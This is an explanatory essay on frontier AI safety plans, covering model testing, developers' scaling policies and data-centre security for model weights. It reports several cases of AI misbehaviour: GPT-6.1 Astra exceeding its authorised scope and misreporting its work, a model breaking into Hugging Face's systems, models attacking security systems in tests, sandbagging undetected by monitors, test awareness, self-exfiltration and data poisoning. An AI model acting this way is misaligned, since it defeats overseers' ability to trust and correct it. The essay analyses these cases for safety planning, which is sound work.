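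Most of these plans leave a large part of the safety research to AI systems. People need good reason to trust that research, but they can build an AI to do it before they solve alignment for superhuman AI. Secure weights, an understanding of scheming and tests that a model cannot fool therefore come early in nearly every plan. Anthropic's roadmap is less explicit about who will do the later research, but its goals for security, monitoring and alignment assessments would serve the same purpose.

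The plans' sharpest disagreement about order is over competition between developers. Bowman assumed that developers would compete and put keeping up near the top of the list. In *AI 2040*, governments restrain competition first, which gives developers time for everything else. Plan C lies between the two, because the company races to build a lead and then uses up most of it. A company that takes Bowman's advice can still switch to Plan C later if its lead is long enough, and it can join an international agreement if governments offer one. But racing leaves governments less time to negotiate that agreement.

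## What must be tested and shown before a model is deployed?

Nearly all published plans depend on testing models for danger, but a test result alone does not make deployment safe. Before the test, someone has to decide which harms to look for and which results would require safeguards. Afterwards, someone has to build those safeguards, argue that they are good enough and decide whether to deploy the model. Each step relies on the one before it, so people rarely notice an early mistake.

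### From a threat model to a decision

Testing starts with a threat model, an account of how a person or the AI system itself could cause severe harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out two for chemical and biological weapons. In one, people with roughly an undergraduate's technical training make or obtain a known type of weapon. In the other, a well-funded team develops a new one, using the model in place of a type of specialist that may number only in the hundreds worldwide. A trial with students reveals little about how much a model would help experienced scientists, so a developer that had considered only the first threat would run the wrong test and could be falsely reassured.

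The next step is to test the model for the relevant ability. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers, explains how to show that a model lacks an ability. Evaluators pick a task that any system with the ability should manage, then try hard to get the model to do it. They may train it further or give it better tools, since a thief who had the weights could do the same. If the model still fails, it very likely lacks the ability. Evaluators who make less effort will underestimate the model, and everyone who relies on their results will assume that no safeguards are necessary. Anthropic (2026) reports on its page of policy updates that some of its tests in 2024 left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step, though the company thought the risk of a large underestimate was low.

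A threshold determines what follows from a test result. Without one, managers decide what counts as dangerous only once the model is ready for release, when they have a commercial reason to be lenient.

The safeguards then have to fit the threat. To prevent misuse, developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, screen questions and answers with classifiers, limit who can use the riskiest abilities, and watch for abuse. OpenAI tested its Astra model on a set of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If a second safeguard independently stopped 90% of the rest, fewer than 1% would succeed. The real figure would probably be higher, because determined attackers keep looking for attempts that get past every safeguard.

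In a safety case, the developer connects this evidence to a particular use of the model. METR's template allows three kinds of argument: that the model is unable to cause the harm, that controls would stop it if it tried, or that it is aligned well enough not to try. Without such an argument, a developer can easily overlook a gap between what it tested and how it plans to use the model. If it tested a model thoroughly as a chatbot and then gave it access to the company's code, none of the test results would apply to the new use, even though they were correct.

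Finally, at Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to deploy the model. If their case rests largely on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve. Under METR's template, a developer stops further frontier development if it cannot confirm within four weeks of starting its evaluation that its security is adequate. Without a rule like this, a developer could continue as if it had passed a test it hasn't finished.

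### What internal use requires

Developers can leave only some of this work until public release. A thief can steal the weights as soon as they exist, so METR's template requires adequate security before a developer builds a model that reaches a dangerous threshold. A model can commit sabotage once staff give it access to important systems, so the template requires a safety case before internal use of a model that can automate AI research. Safeguards against outsiders who want help with a biological weapon can wait until outsiders get access.

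| Step | Needed before internal use | Needed in addition before public release |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Theft, sabotage by the model, misuse by staff | Misuse by outsiders and harm at large scale |
| Tests | Alignment, and abilities that would make the weights dangerous to lose | How well the misuse safeguards withstand attack |
| Safeguards | Secure weights, isolation, monitoring | Refusals, classifiers and limits on access |
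| Safety case | An argument about what the model can reach inside the company | An argument about each product and group of users |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes a similar distinction using two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra, the company's protections for Astra and similar models include an alignment test that can block internal use.

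In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company reported that before broad internal use began, outside evaluators had finished testing for scheming, hacking ability and awareness of being tested. Another reported that its outside safety tests finished only after broad internal use had begun. Anthropic's current policy requires it to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Outsiders can use the analysis to judge the decision to use the model, but it may be published a month too late to influence that decision.

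### If-then commitments

The policies behind these rules began as if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model gains a certain ability, the developer will have certain safeguards in place. These commitments let a company put off expensive measures until they are necessary, and let people who disagree about when AI will become dangerous agree on what to do when it does.

The weakness of an if-then commitment is that the safeguard may take longer to build than the warning time the tests provide. Suppose, for illustration, that tests give four months' warning before a model crosses a threshold and the safeguard takes twelve months to build. The company would then have to start building the safeguard eight months before the tests show any need for it. An if-then commitment works best when the safeguard is quick to build or the company starts early.

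Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, analysts at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies. Anthropic's policy uses numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely open, expecting to define them as it learned more.

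Anthropic later made the policy more flexible. In October 2024, it replaced its fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. It also moved full assessments from every three months to every six, because the shorter interval had forced teams to rush. In March 2025, it dropped the head start that Bowman had wanted, a promise to have tests for the next safety level ready by the time its models reached the current one.

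In May 2025, the month Anthropic first activated ASL-3, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It reasoned that the biological threat came mainly from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, so theft by a few employees would add little. The reasoning is plausible, but a company that writes its own standard can change it just before having to meet it.

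Even so, in explaining a later rewrite of the policy, Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing the company to develop better classifiers against chemical and biological misuse.

### The February 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ greatly at the threshold for automated research, where Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that nobody, including the most capable states, could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. It expects this to require roughly SL4 security. Its own plan consists of the goals in its roadmap and published risk reports.

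Anthropic also dropped its implied promise to pause whenever it could not keep risk acceptably low. Like Bowman, it feared that a developer that fell behind could do little for safety. It added that developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace.

Anthropic still makes two narrower promises to delay. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument for safety. If all the competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until it can match them. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one company has weak safeguards, which is the situation Anthropic says it rewrote the policy to prepare for.

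Anthropic has replaced the old promise with risk reports, published every three to six months, that cover its public models and some internal ones. It has since revised the policy four times, clarifying that it may still pause whenever it sees fit and giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews.

### Why thresholds were hard to apply

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear event that would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the biology tests that were quick and easy to run, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, though the results didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a large trial in a working laboratory to get better evidence. The results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take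 so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

Trials can take longer than the gap between new models. If a trial takes nine months and a new model arrives every three (both figures are invented), the results describe a model three generations old. They can still show that models had already become dangerous, but not that the newest one is safe.

Whether a model can automate AI research was just as hard to judge. In early February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold based on the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, the rewrite removed that threshold and kept only one for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

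Anthropic then had to clarify the new threshold in April and revise it in July. It now considers the threshold met if AI could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI research by AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. The policy gives an example of doubling: if computing power and the efficiency of methods each improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling that pace would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

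This standard is demanding, and it measures the overall pace of progress rather than how much research AI does. If AI greatly sped up research while other sources of progress slowed down, so that the overall pace stayed the same, the models would not meet the July version's acceleration test. Anthropic defends this by saying the test is meant to catch the start of runaway improvement. But developers would already depend heavily on AI in that case, and a scheming model could do a lot of damage. The policy deals with that danger under a separate threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings.

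Incentives add to the problem of uncertainty. Williams and Freund point out that a threshold with expensive consequences gives a company a reason not to admit that it has crossed it. The people who interpret an ambiguous result may also be the ones who would have to announce a pause.

### What GovAI's analysts welcomed and feared

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later viewed it more favourably. They worried mainly that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have drawn public criticism, whereas a report that admits to high risk and justifies deployment anyway will probably draw less. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more open in return.

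They were still less alarmed than some other critics, because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. The old policy already had an escape clause that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. They thought it better to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise the company would not keep. They also welcomed the risk reports, particularly for internal models, and noted that Anthropic had not weakened its existing safeguards.

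Their objection that Anthropic would be evaluating its own work has since become somewhat weaker. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to that of employees.

The company has also delayed a model without having promised to. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), it postponed its newest model on November 30 to develop new protections, and Amodei said he might extend the delay in January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose on the news, so a short pause may cost less than companies fear. But regulators and competitors cannot plan around a delay that depends on one company's judgement at the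 time.

### The OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks

OpenAI has kept named thresholds with required safeguards, and it applies them to each model separately. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion model GPT-6.2 Sol, both released on November 17, are rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but only Astra is rated High for AI self-improvement. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August, after one of its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework that sets these thresholds.

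Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework provides for a review of the safety case before the public launch of a model that reaches one of these levels. The framework extends such reviews to large-scale internal use when a model reaches the levels for advanced AI research.

All three companies still use thresholds to decide when a model is cause for concern. They differ more in what they do once a model reaches one. OpenAI makes deployment depend on sufficient safeguards, while Anthropic commits to its own list of measures and explains in a report why it thinks the remaining risk is justified. A test result can more readily stop a release under OpenAI's approach, provided that the company is willing to act on a result it does not like.

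### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI did act on such a result in September 2026. It had released GPT-6 Astra early that month and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The new model was supposed to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release.

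The reason was alignment. *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within the scope people had authorised, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done during a task. The combination is worse than either fault alone, because a model that oversteps its instructions and hides it is hard to correct.

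Comparing a model with its predecessor avoids some of the problems with thresholds. The older model provides a baseline, so nobody has to define how much deception would be catastrophic. But this is a weak standard, because a model that deceives people slightly less often than the last one could still be more dangerous if it is far more capable or if people trust it with more.

The case also shows how much depended on one company. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. A competitor with the same test results would have been free to decide differently.

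The delay was short. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, roughly two to seven weeks after the planned date for 6.1.

### How far tests can be trusted

A failed alignment test, like that of GPT-6.1 Astra, is fairly strong evidence of a problem, but a pass is weaker evidence of safety. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) attributes the difference to what researchers are trying to establish. Most AI research tries to show that a system can do something, and a few successes may be enough for that, whereas safety research has to show that a system will not do something, even under conditions nobody tried.

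Many tests are also too easy to distinguish a very capable model from a dangerous one. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. During this test, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI based its final judgement partly on experts' assessments of what Astra could do against well-defended software.

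Models that can tell tests from real use are harder to evaluate, because they may behave well only during tests. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that this ability had become more common and that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before deployment.

One response is to make tests resemble ordinary use. In a June 2026 study, OpenAI replayed about 1.3 million real conversations, with identifying details removed, to predict how often a new model would misbehave after launch. AI Brief (2026) reports a median prediction error of a factor of 1.5. If the method predicts 10 cases of a behaviour per 100,000 conversations, a typical true figure would be about 7 or 15. The method also made models less likely to recognise that they were being tested.

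OpenAI extended the study to coding, where a model uses tools as well as writing replies, by simulating the tools. thedailypac's *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that the simulations' realism score rose from 11.6% to 49.5%, where 50% means that a judge cannot tell a simulated run from a real one.

Realistic tests can still miss rare events. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, which received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If a particularly harmful action never occurred in 54,000 tasks, a standard statistical rule would put the 95% upper limit on its true rate at about 3 divided by the number of tasks, or 1 in 18,000. If staff ran 100,000 such tasks a week, the action could happen five or six times a week without contradicting the test. Even this limit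 assumes that the simulated tasks are typical of real use and that the model behaves the same way in both.

In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra may be much better aligned, but it may also have been better at spotting the trap, or its training may have covered this particular temptation. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical review of the launch, argues that some of the behaviour OpenAI counted as better alignment may be a warning sign.

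OpenAI's other findings make it harder to choose between these explanations. Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When OpenAI instructed it to deliberately underperform on an evaluation, the company's monitors did not catch it. OpenAI stresses that it found this largely by telling the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra otherwise broke fewer safety restrictions than Sol. But a model that can underperform undetected weakens the case for safety at an early step, because evaluators can no longer be sure that a model that fails a task is unable to do it.

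Independent checks would help, but research papers rarely include them. Navaie examined 10 alignment papers and found none that cited a replication, audit or outside attack on its central claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share could be as high as 28%, and only one person coded the papers. Developers do somewhat better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

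### Is testing a bottleneck?

People blame tests for delays when the tests only reveal that a model needs stronger safeguards. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical ability in Astra. It released the model 27 days later, after delaying parts of its development to strengthen the safeguards. If a perfect test on August 7 had confirmed the ability, OpenAI would still have had to strengthen the safeguards. A better test would have saved time only if it had shown that Astra lacked the ability.

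GPT-6.1 Astra is similar. Faster evaluation would have revealed the deception sooner, perhaps early enough to correct it during training, but the model's behaviour was the obstacle to release. Anthropic's six-week delay was also for new protections.

Testing becomes a bottleneck when safeguards are too expensive to adopt on suspicion alone. When Anthropic's biology tests gave ambiguous results, it could switch on its ASL-3 safeguards anyway because they were affordable. It doubts this will remain true at higher levels, where some safeguards may be impossible for one company to provide. A developer that cannot adopt safeguards as a precaution needs a test good enough to justify either going ahead or stopping. Governments need such tests too, since they are unlikely to impose costly rules on the grounds that a company is unsure what its own results mean.

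While models are weak, a developer can argue that they are unable to do serious damage and support that claim with ordinary ability tests. As models improve, the developer has to rely on controls or on the model's alignment, and the available tests for both are much less reliable. OpenAI's November 30 proposal for shared industry standards reflects this problem. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not settled what the threshold should be or how a developer would pass.

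## Which security measures need the earliest start?

A developer's tests and safeguards apply only to copies of a model that the developer runs. Someone who steals the weights can use the model without monitoring or access limits. The thief can also train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, as METR's policy director, Painter, noted in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025).

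Running a stolen model costs far less than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per 750 words or so.

Theft of a model's weights can also eliminate the developer's lead, which plans such as Greenblatt's Plan C use for safety work. Suppose a company is eight months ahead of its nearest competitor and intends to use five of those months to make its model trustworthy. If the competitor copies the weights on the first day, the company loses its lead. It can then cut the safety work short, or finish it while a less careful competitor uses the same model. The company might regain its lead if the competitor could run the model but not improve on it. But a model that is good at AI research would help the competitor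 improve on it.

Nobody can undo the theft of a model's weights, so security has to protect them from the day they exist until their theft would no longer be dangerous. RAND found that at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had already leaked irretrievably.

The same security helps contain a model that tries to copy itself out of the company. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a task force on the highest level of AI security, doubted that any system could contain a superintelligence forever, but thought that strong containment could allow time to find better solutions.

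### RAND's five levels

RAND's researchers interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal AI model weights. Some are familiar, such as tricking staff into giving up passwords or exploiting outdated software. Others include bribing employees, tampering with equipment before delivery, and working out secrets from the signals hardware gives off. Some of the tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Eight of the 38 methods are probably out of reach for criminals but not for states, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against those eight.

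The five security levels correspond to five classes of attacker. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks on no particular target | Multifactor login and standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
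| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, interfaces that make copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, strict limits on suppliers, eight independent layers |

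In 2024, RAND thought that most frontier companies could make substantial progress on the lower security levels with modern platforms and established good practice. SL4 partly depended on confidential computing, which protects the weights even while a chip is using them. RAND expected this to be feasible soon, but it was not ready for production in mid-2024. SL5, the highest level, was not yet possible. RAND warned that some of the work for it might take years and would probably need help from national security agencies. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a forum post, suggests that SL5 could take five years of research and development, which would end in 2029 if counted from RAND's report.

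These estimates are old, and even at the time the experts largely agreed only about SL1 and SL2. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, which would make the long projects unnecessary. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state, in which case even SL5 would only make theft slower and more expensive.

RAND also stressed that strong defences against one kind of attack do not make up for weak defences against another. Excellent software security is little help if a spy gets a job in the data centre. A company therefore reaches a security level only when it has finished the slowest measure on its list. RAND generally advised companies to complete one level before spending heavily on the next, but made an exception for those that need several levels within a few years. It advised those companies to start the slow measures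 from the higher levels in parallel. Such a company might have to negotiate with chip makers about SL5 while it is still working on SL3.

In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with the most advanced perhaps doing some of SL4. Companies do not publish their levels, so this was her impression. She thought work on SL5 was about three years late.

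### Buildings, chips and staff

Her task force has since published a list of the measures that have to start first. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drew on about a hundred specialists, including security engineers from frontier developers, for *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Their first draft, from March 2026, concentrates on measures that companies have to plan years in advance. They have in mind attackers equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

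The building is the first measure that takes a long time. Under the draft, the most sensitive work takes place on a network with no outside connection, in rooms based on the US government's rules for handling secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. Shielding keeps electromagnetic signals from escaping, and pipes and cables must pass through the walls without breaking the barrier. Planners should consider the outer layers of protection when choosing the site.

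The weights stay in even more isolated areas, each within a single building, where hardware limits how fast data can leave. For example, if a model takes up 2 terabytes and the hardware lets out 1 megabit per second, an attacker who controlled the whole connection would need about 185 days to get the weights out, even if nobody noticed. The limit works only if the model's normal output is much smaller than its weights. The limit also makes it difficult to train one model at several sites, because large transfers between them would have to travel on encrypted physical media. A company therefore needs to decide before building whether it wants one very large site or several smaller ones.

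Secure AI chips are the second measure that needs an early start. In an ordinary server, a processor called the host manages the AI chips, so an attacker who controls the host may be able to read the model's weights from the chips' memory. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that can shut out the host, encrypt what they send to one another and resist physical tampering. These features take years to develop and have to be in the design before it goes to the factory, so a company that waits until the chips are on sale is too late to influence them. According to the draft, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depended on the host for memory protection, and the protections that chip makers offered did not cover physical attacks.

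Another option may be for a company to allow only a small set of programs on the chips, after checking that they cannot leak the weights, alone or in combination. This would not depend on a chip maker, but it could make the company's own work considerably more complicated.

The third item is staff. Only people with the highest of five internal clearances may enter the secure rooms without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. If a room needs cover day and night, that takes 336 staff hours a week, or at least nine full-time staff before allowing for holidays and illness. The company has to interview these people and their references, monitor them and screen them again every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough to stop a leading state. If it can't, companies may need help from government or even a new law, which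 would have to pass before the data centre could be secure.

Attackers can hide harmful instructions or corrupted examples in the data that a company brings in from outside, and existing methods cannot reliably detect this when the attacker is skilled. The draft calls for research, but nobody can reliably estimate the lead time for this requirement because it depends on a breakthrough.

These measures would be hard to add later. Engineers cannot change a chip's circuits after it is made, and rebuilding a room is expensive and not always possible. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* finds that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper, and sometimes the only option. Companies are building data centres at an unprecedented rate, and they may have to refit or replace any they finish without these measures.

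### Preparing without switching on

The task force wants developers to be able to work under SL5 conditions by 2028 or 2029, and to need no more than six months to switch once they decide to. It does not ask them to work under those conditions now. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* sets a target of three to six months for the switch.

The company does the slow work early, while the weights are less valuable, and puts off the most inconvenient restrictions until it needs them. Splitting the lead time this way also deals with a weakness of if-then commitments, which fail when a safeguard takes longer to build than the warning period that tests provide. Few tests will give several years' notice of a dangerous ability, and six months is more realistic.

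Six months is only a target for the switch, and moving thousands of researchers to an isolated network could reveal problems that small trials missed. The company would also have to recognise when to begin, and Anthropic and METR have already disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold. If managers notice the crossing three months late, a six-month switch leaves the model under weaker security for nine months.

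The target years reflect both what is feasible and how the task force expects AI to develop. In May 2025, Thiergart wanted the option to exist within three years, ideally sooner. The draft standard is mainly for a company on the verge of fully automating AI research, because a thief would then get a model that could build its own successors. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028.

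Anthropic thinks automated AI research is plausible as soon as early 2027, which leaves less time. Even if SL5 were in force on the first day of 2028, it would come most of a year too late. If the preparations last until the end of 2029 and the switch takes another six months, the gap will be more than three years. The Institute for Security and Technology itself thinks that, without a change of course, SL5 will probably arrive after automated AI research.

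Early 2027 is the earliest date Anthropic finds plausible, so the true gap may be smaller. Late protection cannot bring back a stolen model, but it can protect the next one, which will probably be more dangerous. The building is therefore still worth completing even if it is ready a year late, with stopgaps to cover that year.

### Anthropic's security goals

In its public goals, Anthropic divides its effort between quick improvements and slow ones. Its security programme for July 2027 lists improvements, and the company aims to complete a strong majority of them. On October 19, 2026, Anthropic extended the list to the physical security of data centres, which matters more now that it is building its own. It keeps some details out of the public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how close the list would bring it to SL4 or SL5.

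The slower work began in February as a set of "moonshot" projects. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company promised to choose one to three of them by April 1, and each was supposed to produce a working answer to its main questions within six months. The candidates included a trial of continuous vetting for staff in high-risk jobs and a study of confidential computing. Anthropic chose two others. One was a small mock research environment under extreme security, with isolated networks and physical controls, to find out how much the security would slow people down. The other was a way to prove that an output came from a particular set of weights, which would reveal whether someone had secretly altered or replaced the model.

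In May, Anthropic postponed research on the imitation environment in favour of more immediate security work. It also said then that, after early discussions, it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive.

The decision is easy to defend if that forecast is right, because an isolated network would open too late to help, while better ordinary security helps immediately. But a company can make the same argument every year. If powerful AI always seems a year or two away and the network takes three years to build, the company never starts, and it has no isolated network ready if AI takes longer than it expected.

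By October, Anthropic was somewhat more positive. It had built prototype environments, run real workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, and looked into the systems that would take longest to change. It had also begun using some of the necessary controls and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. The second project had produced a working check on the origin of outputs. While building it, Anthropic began digitally signing all model output that moves within the company, which exposed one rare and harmless fault.

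Running a finished model in isolation is easier than doing all of a company's research that way, so this only partly answers the doubts from May. Anthropic also gave little attention to the physical controls in its original plan. These controls are among the slowest items in the SL5 draft, and software prototypes are little help in estimating how long they would take.

### What governments would have to start

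Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, doubts that companies will do enough by themselves. They bear only part of the damage from a theft, and a company that spends heavily on security can fall behind one that does not. Nevo's essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the think tank IFP, proposes a two-to-three-year US government programme covering software, hardware, staff, buildings and shared services such as mock attacks by intelligence agencies.

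Nevo suggested three steps for buildings. Agencies would first study what a data centre at SL5 needs and whether they could convert existing sites. They would then build small pilot facilities that can run models but not train large ones from scratch. Full-scale construction would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

The pilots could also house a model in an emergency, if it turns out after training to be too dangerous to leave where it is. Like the refitted site in the worked schedule, a pilot would only partly substitute for the full building. It could probably protect the weights sooner, but the developer would have to give up most large-scale use of the model while it was there. The pilot would also have to be ready before the emergency.

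The US standards agency NIST has begun work on guidance, but it did not start with the slowest measures. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft from July, covers threats to the computing systems inside AI data centres. The site, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and staff are left to a related project. The analysis is groundwork for later guidelines, and NIST took comments on it until September 25. If companies wait for the finished guidelines before they design anything, they will add NIST's drafting time to the construction time. Designing from the task force's draft would be faster, but companies might have to change some of the work later.

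Existing standards also do too little to control access to checkpoints, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*. A developer saves checkpoints during a long training run so that it can recover from a failure, but each one is also a portable copy of the model.

### The cost to research

The most immediate objection to SL5 is that it would slow a developer down. Under the draft standard, researchers could not write and run code interactively next to the weights, because every program there needs testing and a digital signature before it runs. Thiergart has asked whether a company could keep serving a model to customers at all under SL5. Smaller companies would struggle even more. Painter described a developer with about 30 employees that might have to stop its research and put everyone to work on security.

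Security that slows a developer's research also shrinks the lead it is meant to protect. Suppose a company is six months ahead and strict security slows its research by 20%. In a year, it makes 9.6 months' worth of progress while its competitor makes 12, so its lead shrinks to 3.6 months. Without the security, it would keep its six-month lead unless a theft erased it. Even perfect security therefore preserves more of the lead on average only if the chance of theft without it is above 40%. With a 5% slowdown, that threshold falls to 10%. Making security less of a burden may therefore encourage its adoption as much as better evidence about spies would.

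Thiergart and colleagues try to reduce the burden by applying the strictest rules only to the weights. Automated researchers could still test new code quickly in confined parts of the wider secure network. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others found this unnecessary or unworkable. Better software interfaces would ease the conflict, because most people who use the weights never need to copy them. Both these interfaces and a shorter access list are good candidates for the period before SL5 is ready, because they require no new construction.

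The calculation includes only the lead and leaves out the harm that criminals or a hostile state could do with a stolen model, which would justify a larger slowdown. It also assumes that the competitor doesn't slow down. A rule that bound every developer would remove most of the competitive disadvantage, but the slowdown would still delay useful research.

### Openly released models

Some developers publish their model weights, so guarding copies of them is pointless. If the best open model is four months behind the leading secret one, stealing the secret model gains a thief at most about four months over using the open one. A country with good models of its own has less to gain from stealing, and critics may reasonably ask whether preventing theft is worth tens of billions of dollars.

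Four months can still decide whether a plan works if the plan depends entirely on using a short lead well. The gap may also be wider than it looks, because developers use some models internally before announcing them. But the objection weakens the case for protecting any model that others will soon match. Painter raised the related problem of a developer that believes dangerous models are already widely available. An early answer was an escape clause that let the developer continue if it warned the authorities and called for government action.

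Thiergart's main reply was that if China had caught up with the leading American companies, both sides would have more reason to sabotage each other's work. Once AI does much of the research, losing a few weeks to corrupted data or a subtly altered model could put a company behind for good. A secure data centre would protect against sabotage as well as theft, so it would be useful even if the company had no lead to steal. This is a strong argument for secure buildings, chips and staff, but a weaker one for limits on outgoing data, which do little to stop an attacker from altering something inside.

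### Ideas leak more easily than weights

A competitor can also catch up by stealing the methods behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, cites evidence that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, stealing two years of secret improvements would help a competitor who had none of them as much as having eight times the computing power (2 × 2 × 2).

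Model weights are harder to leak than ideas because they are so large. Nobody can memorise several terabytes, but an engineer can explain a valuable idea over lunch or show it in a few lines of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways such ideas can leak, and the experts they consulted considered human weaknesses highly exploitable even by unsophisticated attackers. Many leaks would happen without any spying, such as when an employee says too much at a conference.

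The RAND team proposes five levels of protection for ideas, to match the five for weights. The central principle is to divide up knowledge so that few people know a whole method. The lower levels require little more than ordinary good practice. The two highest could require isolated offices, government-style vetting, and restrictions on travel, remote work and conversation. These measures would disrupt research more than protecting weights does, since researchers need to exchange ideas all day but seldom need to copy a model. Thiergart thought that dividing knowledge as strictly as the government does would reduce AI companies' productivity too much.

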